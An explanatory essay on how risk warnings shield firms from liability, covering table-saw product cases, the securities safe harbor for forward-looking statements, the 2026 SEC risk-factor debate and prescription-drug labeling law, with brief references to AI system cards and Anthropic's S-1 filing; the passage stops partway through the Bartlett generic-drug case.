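# Risk disclosure as a liability shield, from securities filings and drug labels to AI system cards

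## How a warning can protect the firm that gives it

Risk disclosure means telling people about a danger before they buy, use or invest in something. In the United States, companies that sell shares to the public list what could make the investment lose value, drug makers describe side effects on labels, and toolmakers print warnings on the tool and in the manual. These disclosures can change who pays when harm occurs, because someone who knew of a danger and went ahead often has a weaker claim for damages than someone who did not know. A warning can therefore be a liability shield, which is any rule or fact that makes a claim for damages fail even though harm occurred.

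Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now disclose risks at length too. They publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Earlier, shorter forms are called model cards.

Some AI developers also disclose risks to investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has filed an S-1, the registration statement a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The section listing such risks runs to about 69,800 words. Meta's comparable section had 15,600, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's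 risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. Whether documents like these can protect a company from liability depends on who is suing and over what.

### The claims an injured person can bring

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can demand money from whoever caused it. Most accident cases are about negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a sunken barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

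A customer can seldom prove what went wrong inside a factory. From the 1960s, US courts increasingly held manufacturers to strict liability, under which a claimant must prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), this change made it substantially easier for injured people to recover damages.

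The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises US case law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its Third Restatement, as reproduced in an NYU Law course outline, divides product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked blade on one saw in a thousand. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The third kind of defect is inadequate instructions or warnings. A plaintiff claiming failure to warn therefore argues that the seller should have told users about a danger, while one claiming a design defect argues that the seller should have made the product safer, whatever its warnings said.

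Although design-defect and failure-to-warn claims are nominally subject to strict liability, courts have drifted back toward a negligence standard for both, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts. Liability without fault now applies mainly to manufacturing defects. In a design case, the claimant commonly has to identify a safer, affordable and practical alternative, a test that *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes in discussing AI agents.

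Tort law almost certainly makes AI developers liable for at least some harms already, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls it the default way the United States governs frontier AI. The standard of liability is less settled. Courts are only starting to decide whether software is a product or a service, as Geistfeld notes in *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* (2025). If it is a service, a claimant will generally have to prove negligence.

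### Four routes to protection

A warning protects a firm most directly by fulfilling its legal duty to tell users about a danger. Wilson Hood bought a Ryobi miter saw in Maryland in 1995, read the owner's manual, and the next day removed the blade guards because they kept the blade from passing through a thick piece of wood. He kept working without them, and about twenty minutes later the blade flew off, severed part of his thumb and cut his leg. The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against running it unguarded, but Hood complained that none covered the risk of the blade coming loose. In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation* (1999), Chief Judge Wilkinson held that the warnings were adequate. He reasoned that a maker need not list every possible mishap, and that adding warnings can make a label less effective because people stop reading long ones.

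A warning can also shift responsibility to the person who receives it. Hood argued separately that the saw's design was defective because Ryobi should have foreseen that people would remove the guards. The court rejected this argument, relying on comment j of the Second Restatement. Under that comment, a seller who gives a warning may assume that users will read and heed it, and a product that is safe when they do so is not defective. Because Hood had ignored clear instructions, the court treated his own conduct as the legal cause of his injury. In drug cases, responsibility typically passes to the prescribing doctor, the "learned intermediary" whom the maker may warn instead of the patient.

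Read literally, comment j would let a firm avoid liability for a dangerous design by putting a warning label on it. The American Law Institute closed that gap in the Third Restatement. Its comment l, quoted in *Remove Child Before Washing*, requires a safer design when a firm can reasonably adopt one and a warning would leave a significant risk. Courts had already moved in the same direction. Wilkinson cited *Klein v. Sears* (1992), in which a Maryland court found advice such as keeping one's hands out of the blade's path too vague to excuse selling a saw without guards. In *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, a California court reasoned that an adequate warning defeats a failure-to-warn claim but is only one factor in a design case. Hood's defeat is therefore weaker support for a general shield than it first appears, because Ryobi had fitted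 the guards and the customer removed them.

Ryobi lost a design case in Massachusetts after Carlos Osorio's hand slipped into the blade of one of its table saws in 2005. The saw had cost his employer $179. Osorio's main witness, who had invented a brake that stops the blade on contact with flesh, testified that it would add less than $150 to the price. Ryobi countered that a small saw might not absorb the force of the stop, and that the brake would add weight and could trigger by mistake on wet wood. The jury awarded $1.5 million. Judge Torruella upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011) because under Massachusetts law the jury weighs the severity and likelihood of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design.

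Disclosure works differently when the complaint is that the firm misled someone. An optimistic statement that would mislead on its own can be fair when accompanied by a list of risks. Suppose a saw company tells investors that it expects sales to double, but that a pending lawsuit could force a recall. An investor who loses money in the recall will struggle to show that the forecast was misleading. Congress wrote a version of this rule into a safe harbor, a legal provision that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. This protects the firm against investors who complain about what it told them, but does little against a bystander whom the product injures, because the bystander's claim does not depend on a forecast.

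Finally, official approval of the wording can block a claim outright. Under the rule of preemption, federal law displaces conflicting state law, including state damages claims. Pesticide makers must use the label that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved, and a federal statute bars states from adding their own labelling requirements. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices held that federal law preempted his claim, which would have required a warning that the EPA did not require.

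Monsanto's label did not mention cancer, so the firm prevailed against Durnell because the label had been approved, not because it had disclosed the risk. Such approval can protect a firm whether or not its label carries a warning. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects firms under similar approval schemes to invoke the ruling.

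### When a warning counts against the firm

A warning is also evidence that the firm knew about the risk. Hood tried to prove Ryobi's knowledge by pointing to another customer who had sued over a similar accident in the 1980s. If Ryobi's manual had warned about loose blades, the warning would have shown that it knew. Such a warning can therefore defeat a failure-to-warn claim but strengthen a design-defect claim, in which the claimant has to show that the risk was foreseeable.

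The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the US president, concluded in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that information about how AI systems work and fail can help injured people trace the cause and bring a case. It added that developers can also benefit, by learning which processes they could defend in court. The Future Society, a group that commented to the agency, worried about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to evade liability.

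*Operational Agency* (2026) extends the argument about knowledge to records that no one wrote as a warning. If a system's logs contain a prediction that some way of talking to users carries a high risk of emotional distress, a developer who did nothing has failed to anticipate a foreseeable harm. This is a proposal by legal scholars, not a court's holding, but it rests on the ordinary idea that a firm must act on what it knows.

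### The guard and the label

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of rule matters. A saw causes an average of $200 in injury costs per unit sold. A $50 guard would prevent all of that harm, while a $1 warning would prevent $20 of it because a few users would take more care.

| What the firm does | Harm that remains | Firm's cost if it pays for harm | Firm's cost if a warning ends liability |
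|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Warning alone | $180 | $181 | $1 |
| Guard alone | $0 | $50 | $50 |

A saw maker that must pay for injuries will fit a $50 guard, because the guard prevents $180 of expected harm per saw. If a $1 warning ends that liability, the firm saves $49 by giving the warning instead, and users bear the $180. The combined cost to the firm and its customers rises from $50 to $181 per saw. Leaving off the guard is still negligent under Hand's formula, because the burden of prevention (B) is $50 and the expected harm (P × L) is $180.

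A warning can have this result even if it only partly shields the firm from liability. If p is the chance that an injured user recovers full damages despite the warning, the warning alone costs the firm 1 + 180p dollars, which is less than $50 as long as p is below 49/180, or about 27%.

The example's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that most people ignore the label. A warning that prevented more than $151 of harm would be better value than the guard. If buyers fully understood the remaining danger, they would pay up to $180 more for a guarded saw, so the firm could sell guards at a profit even without the threat of a lawsuit.

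Real saws have a similar gap between the cost of injuries and the cost of preventing them. In the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the agency's staff put injury costs at $3,503 per bench saw, the small portable type, over a ten-year life. They assumed that technology of the kind Osorio's witness had invented would avoid 90% of this, or $3,153, while prices might rise by as much as $285 to $700. The estimated benefit is uncertain because 69% of injury costs across all table saws were for pain and suffering, which the staff valued from jury awards. Many woodworkers told the agency that users should accept the risk and decide for themselves whether to pay for the device. The Commission withdrew the proposal in September 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave no reason except that the Commission no longer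 intended to issue a final rule.

### Legal effect and behavioural effect

The saw example combines two claims about disclosure that need separate evidence, one about its legal effect (whether it defeats lawsuits for damages) and one about its behavioural effect (whether it lowers the pressure on anyone to reduce the risk). A firm whose warning would defeat every lawsuit might still fix the danger because it fears how its customers or insurers will react. Conversely, even a warning that fails in court might leave users, regulators and the firm's own managers feeling that someone has dealt with the danger.

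Evidence of a warning's legal effect comes from statutes that attach protection to a document and from court rulings, especially those in which a judge names the disclosure as the reason a claim fails. But rulings are an incomplete record because they omit people who read a warning and decide not to sue, and they contain little about settlements.

Testing the behavioural effect requires evidence of whether firms redesign less or spend less on safety once they have warned, whether users take more care, and whether investors and regulators ask for less. Motives are hard to establish from outside. Osorio alleged that the big saw makers had all held back from adopting the blade brake because if one firm adopted it, the rest would be exposed to liability. The jury did not have to accept that claim to find in his favour.

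Even injury counts can mislead. The Consumer Product Safety Commission studied an industry standard that had required better blade guards on new table saws since 2010. In a study of 2017 accidents, the risk of injury was 7.19 times greater on saws that did not meet the standard, yet total injuries showed no decline through 2021. The commission's staff suggested that buyers of the newer saws may have been more careful to begin with. Comparing firms that warn more with firms that warn less has the same problem, because a firm with more dangerous products has more to disclose.

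## Securities law: cautionary statements and risk factors

US securities law has unusually detailed rules on what a warning must contain before it protects the firm that gave it. These rules matter when an investor buys shares or bonds, loses money, and sues the company for being too optimistic. The investor must prove that the company made a statement that was both misleading and material. Under a Supreme Court test from 1976, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. Warnings published alongside a forecast can defeat the claim on either point.

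### The Taj Mahal bonds

In 1988 companies controlled by Donald Trump sold $675 million of bonds to finish building the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The bonds paid 14% interest when sound corporate bonds yielded about 9%. In the prospectus, the document that describes a new security to buyers, the sellers said they believed the casino would earn enough to cover its debts. The casino opened in April 1990 and soon failed to earn that much. Bondholders sued, arguing that the sellers had no reasonable basis for their belief.

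The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993). Judge Edward Becker pointed to warnings elsewhere in the prospectus that the casino was unfinished, that it had no history of earnings, and that the sellers could not assure buyers it would earn enough to pay its debts. Becker held that a reasonable investor who had read these warnings would not have found the optimistic sentence important. The sentence was therefore immaterial, and a judge could dismiss the claim before the bondholders gained access to the sellers' internal documents.

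Lawyers call this rule the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, after a phrase in a 1977 appeals ruling. Becker limited it by requiring cautions to be "substantive and tailored to the specific future projections" that the investor was challenging, so a blanket statement that an investment is risky would ordinarily not be enough.

### The 1995 safe harbor

Two years later Congress put a similar rule into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act (PSLRA), which it passed over President Clinton's veto. Legislators were responding to concerns that lawsuits discouraged managers from giving investors useful forecasts, according to *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a study of how judges and regulators treat risk disclosures. The Act created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and business plans.

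The safe harbor protects a company that satisfies either of two prongs. Under the cautionary-language prong, a claim fails if the company identified its statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" naming important factors that could make the results differ materially. This prong also covers statements that are immaterial for any other reason. Under the knowledge prong, a claim fails unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Recklessness is enough for an ordinary securities fraud claim, so the knowledge prong can protect a company that spoke recklessly and gave no warning.

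Because the prongs are alternatives, a company with a good enough warning can in principle publish a forecast it knows is false and still owe investors nothing. The congressional report on the bill told judges to examine only the warning, not the speaker's state of mind. The Eleventh Circuit followed that reading in *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), as did the Ninth Circuit in *In re Cutera* (2010). The First Circuit remarked in 2005 that the statute grants, within limits, a "license to defraud".

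Congress made this choice so that a judge could end a case early by looking only at the warning. Investors need emails and testimony to find out what executives believed, and the cost of producing these can push a company to settle a weak case. The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still pursue a company for a forecast it knew to be false.

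### What makes a warning meaningful

Congress never defined "meaningful". In *Ivax*, a generic drug maker issued hopeful statements in 1996 and then reported a quarterly loss of $179 million. Of that loss, $104 million was a write-down of goodwill, the amount the company had paid for other businesses beyond the value of their separate assets. Ivax had listed several risks but not a goodwill write-down. The Eleventh Circuit held that the list was good enough, because a company that has warned of risks of similar significance need not name the one that later occurs.

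The Seventh Circuit was more demanding in *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004). Baxter, a medical products company, had forecast that revenue would grow by a percentage in the low teens. When its results disappointed, the share price fell from $43 to $32. Shareholders alleged that Baxter already knew about plant closures and a sterility failure in its manufacturing but kept repeating the same list of risks. Judge Frank Easterbrook agreed the law does not demand perfect foresight. But he could not tell whether Baxter had listed the risks it considered important when it made the forecast, so he let the shareholders look for evidence.

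Under *Asher*, a judge deciding whether a company left out a major risk has to consider what the company knew about that risk, even though the test was supposed to exclude that knowledge.

In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit upheld dismissal under the knowledge prong even though the company's warning failed the cautionary-language prong. In May 2001, American Express told investors that losses on its high-yield debt would be substantially lower for the rest of the year than in the first quarter. In July it announced an $826 million charge. The company had warned of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector", but it had not changed that wording after learning of new trouble in its own portfolio. The court found the warning too vague to be meaningful, but it ruled for the company because the investors had not shown that executives actually knew the forecast was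 false.

In *In re Harman* (2015), the District of Columbia Circuit revived a case against Harman International, a maker of portable navigation devices. Shareholders alleged that Harman had forecast healthy sales while its inventory of ageing devices built up, and that its warnings didn't mention the buildup. The court held that a cautionary statement cannot be meaningful if it is misleading in light of what has already happened.

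Two New York rulings from 2026, compared in a June 2026 review by the law firm Katten, show how much detail judges now expect. MongoDB, which sells database software, had warned that customers might use its main product, Atlas, more slowly than it expected. They did, but the judge dismissed the shareholders' case because the company had described its own product and the ways in which demand for it could weaken. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, had warned that its profit margins would fall as it sold more sensors for driver-assistance systems, and had explained why. The judge in that case allowed the claim to proceed because Hesai had not told investors how large the gap was between its margins on the two product lines.

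However, Katten also quotes a 2024 ruling on the software firm SolarWinds, in which the judge noted that a very precise warning can itself mislead investors or help attackers.

### One forecast, step by step

Alder Tools, a hypothetical publicly traded saw maker, had revenue of $400 million last year. In its February annual report, it forecasts $500 million for this year, including $160 million from a single retailer. The retailer's contract expires at the end of June, and the retailer does not renew it. Alder loses half a year of those sales, or $80 million, and ends the year with $420 million. The share price falls by 30% and shareholders sue.

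The judge first separates the forecast from statements of fact. The $500 million figure is forward-looking. If Alder also wrote that orders were currently running ahead of plan, that sentence describes the present, so the shareholders can sue over it if it was false.

Alder's report labels the figure as forward-looking and lists risks beside it. If the chief executive had announced the figure on a conference call, it would have been enough to tell listeners that it was a forecast and direct them to a written list of risks.

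The judge then reads the list. A line such as "demand for our products may fall" would probably not protect Alder, because it could apply to any company. Suppose Alder instead wrote that one retailer accounts for about a third of expected sales and may not renew its contract when it ends in June. This warning is specific to Alder and describes the risk that caused the shortfall, so the judge dismisses the claim.

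Suppose the chief executive had privately expected all along that the retailer would leave and revenue would be $420 million. Under *Ivax*, Alder still wins, because the warning was accurate and the executive's private opinion does not matter.

The result could change if the retailer had already told Alder by letter in January that it was leaving. The phrase "may not renew" would then present a decision already made as a mere possibility, and under *Harman* the warning would not be meaningful. Alder would have to rely on the knowledge prong. The shareholders could proceed if the chief executive had read the letter, but Alder could still win if it had reached only a sales manager, because the PSLRA requires actual knowledge by an executive officer who made or approved the company's statement.

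### Present facts and first share sales

Companies often mix facts and forecasts in one sentence, and courts have disagreed about how to treat such sentences. In *Ivax*, the Eleventh Circuit treated an entire list as forward-looking even though it contained both. The Ninth Circuit separated the two in *In re Quality Systems* (2017), where executives of a medical software company had described a healthy sales pipeline alongside their growth forecasts. It held that the safe harbor did not cover the pipeline description. It added that when a forecast rests on a false statement about the present, hardly any warning short of admitting the falsehood will be adequate.

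Congress also excluded some statements from the safe harbor entirely, including those made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors can't check such a company's forecasts against a record of earlier public ones. The company can still invoke the judge-made bespeaks caution doctrine, which does not depend on the PSLRA. Anthropic would have to rely on that doctrine for forecasts in its S-1.

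Buyers in a public offering also have a stronger claim. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is generally liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement even if the error was innocent. Because good faith is no defense, a warning protects a company going public mainly by making a hopeful statement less misleading.

### The duty to list risks

The SEC requires companies to publish warnings, though they would have a reason to do so even without the requirement. In 1964 it advised sellers of speculative securities to summarise the main risks in "short, concise paragraphs" in their prospectuses, and in 1982 it made this a rule for all offerings. *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling* (Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault, 2026) traces this history from the viewpoint of lawyers who represent investors.

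In 2005 the SEC extended the risk-factor requirement to annual and quarterly reports. Paul Atkins, now the agency's chair, voted for the change as a commissioner. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The risk-factor section became one of the longest in the average annual report.

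The rule is now in Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main requirements for disclosure outside the financial statements. Since the rule was amended in 2020, companies have had to discuss "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones. They must also put any generic risks at the end under a separate heading, and add a summary of up to two pages if the section exceeds 15 pages.

These amendments did not shorten the lists. Many companies kept their long sections and added a summary at the top. Among S&P 500 companies, the average section grew from just over 12 pages in 2020 to nearly 14 in 2024, according to a report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California cited in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026).

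Companies write so much generic text, even though judges insist on specific warnings, partly because a long list has little downside and might help. Eric Juergens, a corporate lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that risk factors are "like a free insurance policy". Judges may also be more lenient than their stated standard suggests, since *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* found that they rejected longer and less specific warnings less often.

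### Warning of a risk that has already happened

A warning about the future can imply something about the present. In a 2018 case, a New York judge gave the example of a company that warns the price of its main raw material may rise above $5 next quarter. Investors could reasonably conclude that the price is currently below $5. If it is already $6, the warning has misled them. In 1996, another New York judge, Milton Pollack, compared a company that gives such a misleading warning to a hiker who warns a companion about a possible ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

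Google's parent company, Alphabet, faced this argument over its social network, Google+. In early 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet referred investors to its existing risk factors, which described such problems as possibilities, and said the risks had not materially changed. The press revealed the flaw in October. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over those reports, and the company later settled for $350 million.

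Facebook told investors that improper access to user data "could harm our reputation and adversely affect our business". By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused Facebook users' data. When the extent of the misuse emerged in 2018, Facebook's share price fell sharply. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that shareholders had adequately alleged that Facebook presented the risk as hypothetical. Facebook had already paid $100 million to settle with the SEC in 2019, and the Federal Trade Commission had imposed a $5 billion penalty over the underlying conduct, as Ormsbee and colleagues recount.

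Facebook asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a company must disclose that a risk has materialised in the past if it knows of no continuing danger to its business. The justices heard the case in November 2024 but dismissed it later that month, stating only that they should not have agreed to hear it. This left in place both the Ninth Circuit's ruling and a conflicting one from the Sixth Circuit. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit had held that risk factors warn investors of future harm and "are not meant to educate investors on what harms are currently affecting the company".

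Other courts have since sided with investors. In 2025 the Second Circuit revived a case against Peloton, which sells exercise bikes. The company had warned that excess inventory might force it to cut prices when, according to the shareholders, it was already discounting bikes it could not sell. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled similarly in a case against the toymaker Funko, which had warned of inventory and warehouse problems that were allegedly already under way. The court held that the PSLRA did not protect these warnings because they implied the problems had not yet occurred.

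All these rulings decided whether a case could go ahead, not whether the company had misled anyone. The judge in the SolarWinds case observed that decisions upholding a fraud claim over the text of a risk warning are "relatively uncommon".

### The 2026 reform debate

In his February speech, Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and asked what they were for. He made a proposal for each possible answer.

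Atkins suggested that if risk factors exist to inform investors, the SEC or the company could publish a standard list of risks that affect nearly every business, such as natural disasters, geopolitical conflict and new legislation. A company would refer to that list and use its annual report to describe its own risks.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has suggested that if the main purpose of risk factors is to defend against lawsuits, the SEC could create a new safe harbor. A company would not be liable for failing to disclose the effects of publicised events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies. This would reverse the bargain Congress made in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which rewards companies for giving warnings.

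The new protection might change less than it first appears to. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. Companies therefore already have some freedom to say nothing about a generic risk. Omissions in a registration statement carry more legal risk because the Securities Act does impose liability for them.

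The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) backed a safe harbor for generic events. The Chamber complained that risk factors had become a source of liability instead of a shield against it. It also asked the SEC to declare that risk factors are forward-looking and make no claim, express or implied, about present or past facts. The stock exchange operator Nasdaq made a similar request. Such a rule would remove the basis on which investors won in *Alphabet*, *Facebook* and *Funko*. A company could then describe a problem in its risk factors as a possibility even after it had happened.

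Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued that investors need company-specific information most when a risk is widespread. When a war or natural disaster threatens every firm, investors want to know how exposed each one is and how it plans to cope. CalPERS, the California public pension fund, agreed with companies that boilerplate does not help investors but opposed replacing company-specific disclosures with a general list. The New York City Comptroller's office defended the existing threat of lawsuits, telling the SEC that "liability drives reliability," according to Bloomberg Government.

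Both sides may also struggle with the word "most". The law firm Foley & Lardner warned in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, its analysis of the speech, that courts could disagree about which events are likely to affect most companies. Ormsbee and colleagues asked whether data breaches would count. Nearly every large company faces them, so a broad reading might have excused Facebook from disclosing the risk at all.

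Atkins returned to Regulation S-K in July, in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026). By then the SEC had received more than 100 comment letters. He spoke favourably of letting companies omit any required item that is immaterial to their investors, but did not mention the safe harbor for risk factors. He also told companies they were responsible for the length of their own filings.

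The SEC had still made no formal proposal on risk factors by early December 2026. Its agenda had set October as the target for a broader proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices" (Fenwick, *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda*, 2026). Haughey (2026), in *Securities Alert*, expected a longer wait because Regulation S-K needed so many amendments. On November 13 the SEC proposed changes to part of the regulation (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026), but its list of affected rules in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) omits Item 105, which covers risk factors.

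## Drug law: what a label warning protects a manufacturer from

A drug maker often cannot remove a side effect the way a saw maker can add a guard, because the chemical action that harms a few patients also helps the rest. US law therefore lets an adequate warning give a drug maker much of the protection from liability that a safer design gives other manufacturers.

### Unavoidably unsafe products

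The American Law Institute adopted this approach in its Second Restatement of 1965. Section 402A made sellers strictly liable for defective products, but its comment k exempted products that nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. The comment's leading example, reproduced in the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Comment k*, is the Pasteur rabies vaccine. The vaccine often had serious side effects, but doctors were right to give it because rabies leads to "a dreadful death". Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and supplies proper directions and a proper warning. An injured patient can still sue for negligence.

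Courts disagree about which drugs qualify. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), California's highest court extended the exemption to all prescription drugs, reasoning that fear of liability could raise prices or keep useful drugs off the market. Other courts decide drug by drug. In Arkansas, a warning does not protect the maker unless the maker also proves that no feasible alternative design would have served the drug's purpose at less risk (Bates and Jackson 2023).

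The Third Restatement is more favorable to drug makers because it treats a drug's design as defective only if well-informed doctors would not prescribe the drug to any class of patients. A drug that helps one small group and endangers everyone else passes this test, so the warning has to deter doctors from prescribing it outside that group.

If a drug's warning was adequate, comment k leaves the cost of side effects with the patients who suffer them. Suppose a drug injures ten of its million users, and each injury costs $1 million. Strict liability would make the maker pay $10 million, which it could recover by charging each user $10 more. Under comment k, the ten patients bear the whole cost. In *Generic Product Risks*, Page argued for strict liability in such cases. He reviewed the debate that preceded section 402A and found comment k too ambiguous to settle whether the section covered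 dangers inherent in a product.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

The learned intermediary rule lets a drug maker warn the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits, and the patient cannot legally obtain the drug without a prescription. A federal appeals court coined the phrase in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), and nearly every state now follows the rule. The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would apply a similar idea to AI tools that professionals use.

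The rule also makes it harder to prove that an inadequate warning caused the injury, because the patient usually has to show that a better one would have changed the doctor's decision. Karen Bartlett, whose case later reached the Supreme Court, lost her failure-to-warn claim over a painkiller because her doctor admitted he had not read the label. California relaxed this requirement in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024). A patient there can also prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment.

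Under the usual rule, a drug maker need only warn the doctor, but courts make exceptions when no doctor exercises individual judgement. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a Texas public clinic had given polio vaccine to a baby, and the Fifth Circuit held that the maker should have ensured that a warning reached the parents. New Jersey added an exception for drugs that firms advertise directly to patients in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), a case about a contraceptive implant. Texas declined to adopt that exception in 2012. West Virginia's highest court rejected the rule itself in 2007, but the legislature restored it in 2016.

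### What makes a warning adequate

An adequate warning has to convey how serious and how likely the harm is, in terms its audience will understand. Carole MacDonald took contraceptive pills for about three years before a stroke disabled her in 1976. The maker's booklet warned of life-threatening blood clots in the brain but did not use the word "stroke". In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), the highest court in Massachusetts reinstated a jury verdict in her favour. It held that the maker had to warn women directly, because they often choose the pill themselves and see a doctor about it only once a year. It also held that the jury could reasonably find the booklet inadequate because it omitted the word "stroke".

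Even a label that names the exact injury can be inadequate if it doesn't say how to avoid it. Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein, a method called "IV push". The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her hand and then her forearm.

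Phenergan's label warned that injection into an artery could lead to gangrene and amputation, but it included no instruction to use an IV drip instead, which almost eliminates the risk. A drip starts with saline, which will not flow properly if the tube is in an artery, so the clinician notices the mistake before giving the drug. The jury found the warning inadequate and awarded $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for Levine's settlement with the clinic.

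### Approval as a minimum standard

Wyeth argued that federal law preempted Levine's claim because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

Wyeth first argued that it could not have obeyed both Vermont law and federal law. Justice John Paul Stevens answered that under an FDA rule called "changes being effected", a firm can strengthen a warning as soon as it files the change with the agency, without waiting for approval. The firm needs new information, but a new analysis of old data counts, and Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations. The FDA can still reject such a change afterwards, so Wyeth could have won with "clear evidence" that the agency would have done so, but it had no such evidence.

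Wyeth also argued that juries would interfere with Congress's decision to entrust labels to an expert agency. Stevens replied that Congress had expressly preempted some state requirements for medical devices in 1976 but had never done so for prescription drugs. The pesticide statute that defeated John Durnell's claim over Roundup does contain an express preemption provision. The Court also gave no weight to a 2006 statement in which the FDA called its approvals both a floor and a ceiling. The agency had previously called them a floor and had changed its position without inviting the states to comment.

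In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito counted six warnings about IV push on the label and doubted that a stronger one would have helped, according to FDA Law Blog. There was also evidence that the physician assistant had exceeded the recommended dose and continued injecting after Levine complained of pain. But the jury had found that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury, and Wyeth no longer contested that finding.

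### Why generic makers have more protection

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Studies have found it in up to 29% of patients who take the drug for that long. The label had mentioned the disorder since 1985, but the women argued that it greatly understated the risk. In 2009 the FDA ordered a "black box" warning, its strongest kind, against taking the drug for more than 12 weeks in all but rare cases.

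The women's doctors had prescribed the brand-name drug Reglan, but their pharmacists supplied generic copies. Under a 1984 law, a generic maker can skip the original clinical trials by showing that its drug is equivalent to the brand-name one, but its label must match the brand-name label. In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this duty of "sameness" preempted the women's claims, because the generic makers could not strengthen the label on their own or send doctors letters containing substantial new warnings.

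The makers could have asked the FDA to work with the brand-name firm on a better label for everyone. Justice Clarence Thomas held that this did not matter, because the test is whether a firm can satisfy state law without an agency's permission and help. He conceded that, from the women's perspective, allowing Levine's claim but not theirs "makes little sense".

Bartlett's case closed off much of the alternative route, a design-defect claim. She had taken generic sulindac, a painkiller, and developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a skin-destroying reaction that left her severely disfigured and nearly blind. The label listed the disease as a possible adverse reaction, but its warnings referred only to severe skin reactions and deaths, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett*. A New Hampshire jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and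 awarded her $21 million.

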